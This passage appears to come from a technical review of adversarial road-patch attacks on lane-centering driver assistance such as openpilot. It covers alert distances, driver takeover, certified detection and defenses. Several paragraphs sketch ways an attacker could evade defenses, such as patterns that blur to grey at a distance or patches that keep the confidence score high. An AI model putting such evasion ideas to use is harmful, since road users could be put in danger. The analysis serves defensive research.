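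At 29 m/s, an alert must come when the patch is still 54 m away to give the driver 2.5 s before the car leaves its lane. At that distance, the patch fills 0.46% of the model input and is 8 pixel rows tall. An alert at 43.4 m, the closest distance at which the patch's enclosing rectangle fits a 1% budget, would give the driver only 2.1 s. At 20 m/s (45 mph), an alert at 39 m would give the driver 2.5 s. These distances and times are based on the average success time of 0.89 s.

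Without an alert, few drivers would intervene. In an online survey, Sato and colleagues showed 100 people a series of pictures of a patch on a local road and asked whether they would take over driving. At 2.5 s before the attack succeeded, fewer than 15% said they would for the two fainter patterns, about the same as for a clean repair patch. Even for the most visible pattern, fewer than 25% said they would take over before the patch began to affect the steering.

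The car's own warnings came too late or not at all in the Toyota Camry test, which used injected lane detections and no patch. The lane departure warning never sounded because it relied on the same false lane detections as the steering. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 s before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated.

### Approaches from 50 m and 100 m

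In the main experiments, the patch first appears 7 m from the car, so they don't test whether it has any effect from farther away. The LGSVL simulations cover the whole approach, starting the car 50 m or 100 m before the patch. In these simulations, the car first corrected its position in the lane, then veered left and crashed. Without the patch, its largest deviation averaged at most 1.8 cm.

The average success time was 0.97 s on the highway at 29 m/s and 1.36 s on the local road at 20 m/s. The car travels 28 m and 27 m in those times (calculated), so if timing had started when the car was 50 m from the patch, it would have crashed more than 20 m before reaching it. Timing probably started later, so these figures can't be used to work out how far away the car was when the patch began to mislead the detector.

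The simulation shows that seeing the road early is not enough to protect the car. At 29 m/s, the car receives about 34 frames between 50 m and the near edge of the patch, or about 69 from 100 m (calculated). The lane detector carries information from each frame to the next, so it already had information from earlier frames when the patch became large in the image. The attack still succeeded from every starting position.

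This memory also complicates certification. Yatsura and colleagues prove their guarantee for a model whose output depends on one image. A detector that remembers earlier frames could carry an error from one frame into the next, so its guarantee would have to cover the whole sequence, including frames in which the patch appears larger than the single-image guarantee allows.

### Why a distant patch may raise no alert

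Certified detection need not raise an alert for a patch 50 m away that has no effect on the segmentation. Its guarantee applies to each image separately, so a frame without an alert does not rule out a change in the output a second later.

An attacker could exploit this gap with a pattern that a distant camera can't resolve. At 40 m, one pixel row covers 1.44 m of road, so light and dark bands that repeat every 1.44 m along the road would average out to an even grey. When the patch is 7 m away, the nearest pair of bands spans 27 rows and is clearly visible (both figures are calculated). Variation across the road remains visible from much farther away, so the attacker would have to limit it.

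The published attack may not need to be hidden this way. In the main experiments, Sato and colleagues optimized the patch only for frames from 7 m onwards, so the optimization did not reward an effect at 40 m. An attacker who expected a long-range alarm could also require the detected lane to stay unchanged in distant frames. Nobody appears to have tested such a patch against a certified defense.

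If an alert appears, the car still needs a rule for acting on it. With column masks, Demasked Smoothing raised false alerts at about 20% of pixels in general photographs, so a few alerts near the horizon would be poor evidence of an attack. A car that handed control to the driver at every alert would do so constantly, but a stricter rule could miss a patch that affects only a thin band of pixels.

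### Using the early view without a certificate

An ordinary detector can look for a suspicious object even if the lane output is still correct. For instance, it could be trained to recognize large repair patches and slow the car when it found one. But it would have to distinguish attack patches from the many harmless repairs on real roads, and an attacker could design a pattern to evade it.

*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) used the confidence score that openpilot's lane detector already outputs for each lane line. This score dropped sharply as the car approached a dirty road patch, but stayed fairly stable on roads with no patch or with a pattern that did not work as an attack.

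When the score falls below a threshold, their defense replaces the current lane output with the most confident one from the last seven frames (0.35 s). It then estimates how uncertain each point on the lane lines is, partly by running the network 20 times with some of its connections randomly switched off. It uses these estimates to plan a more cautious path, and it also brakes.

In simulation at 20 m/s, with patches placed 40, 80 or 120 m along the road, the car strayed 0.8 to 1.2 m sideways with the original software and 0.1 to 0.4 m with the defense, a reduction of 55% to 91% depending on the patch. With the defense, the car would stay inside a 3.6 m highway lane, but 0.4 m exceeds the 0.285 m margin of the 2.7 m local lane that Sato and colleagues assume.

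These results don't show how well the defense would work against an attacker who knew about it. Jiao and colleagues used the original attack method, which isn't designed to keep the confidence score high. A patch that bent the detected lane lines without lowering the score would leave the defense switched off.

The seven-frame memory is also too short to include a certified view. When a car travelling at 20 m/s is 7 m from the patch, the oldest stored frame was taken about 14 m away, where a 36 m patch already fills 9.8% of the model input (calculated).

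With a longer memory, the car could in principle combine the early view with a recovery certificate, which its software can check on the frame it receives. The car would store the lane shape while the patch still fits the 0.5% recovery budget, at 56.8 m or farther, and follow that shape until the patch had left the picture. At 29 m/s, it would drive about 87 m, or 3.0 s, on the remembered lane, and a constant heading error of half a degree would carry it out of a highway lane over that distance (all calculated). At 56.8 m, a 10 cm lane line is also only 1.6 px wide (calculated), so few of its pixels might be certified. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

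### Evidence on when patches take effect

In the scale-model test of openpilot, the printed patch had nearly its full effect from the equivalent of 9 m, the farthest position tried, so its influence must begin farther away. For Tesla's lane detector, a sticker 1 cm wide could create a false lane from 15 m, where that test drive began, so neither test shows how far away the effect starts.

Recent physical tests used other kinds of attack. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test in which a car approached a pedestrian from 20 m and filmed a patch printed on A4 paper and attached to the pedestrian's chest. The object detector missed the pedestrian continuously from less than 4 m away until the collision. This lasted more than 2 s, so the car's average speed over that distance was below 2 m/s (calculated). At 4 m from the reference camera,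 the sheet would fill about 2.5% of the model input (calculated). The test supports the idea that a patch can be most dangerous at close range, but it is a poor guide to the distance at which a road patch starts to bend the detected lane lines, because it used an upright sheet and an object detector.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected false lane lines in front of small research cars moving at 1 to 2 m/s, causing large steering deviations. The projector switched on 5 s into each 13 s run, so the experiment was not designed to find the distance at which the lines would first have an effect.

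### Interventions in a newer openpilot

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after a patch has misled openpilot v0.9.7. They altered its predicted road curvature by 3% whenever the simulated car drove over the area where a patch would lie, rather than showing the software a patch. The set-up therefore fixed the distance at which the attack began, and the results do not show whether a patch would fool the newer detector.

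Every run with altered curvature ended in an accident when no intervention was available. The best combination tested prevented 53% of the accidents. It included a simulated driver, checks on the steering and speed commands, and emergency braking with its own sensor. The simulated driver alone prevented 48% with a reaction time of 2.5 s, 78% with 1.0 s and 40% with 3.5 s.

Faster reactions helped in the simulation, so an early alert would probably help too, if one appeared. Cutting the reaction time from 2.5 s to 1.0 s has roughly the same effect as warning the driver 1.5 s earlier, or 34 m of road at the simulated speed of 50 mph (calculated). But the simulated driver follows fixed rules, reacting when the car gets too close to a line or when a lane departure warning goes off, and that warning did not go off in the Camry test.

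Emergency braking is also less promising against dirty road patches than these results suggest. On its own, it prevented up to 41% of the accidents from altered curvature, but Chen and colleagues attribute this to the car accelerating towards a vehicle ahead, which triggered the brakes. Sato and colleagues assume a clear road, where there would usually be no vehicle close enough to trigger them.
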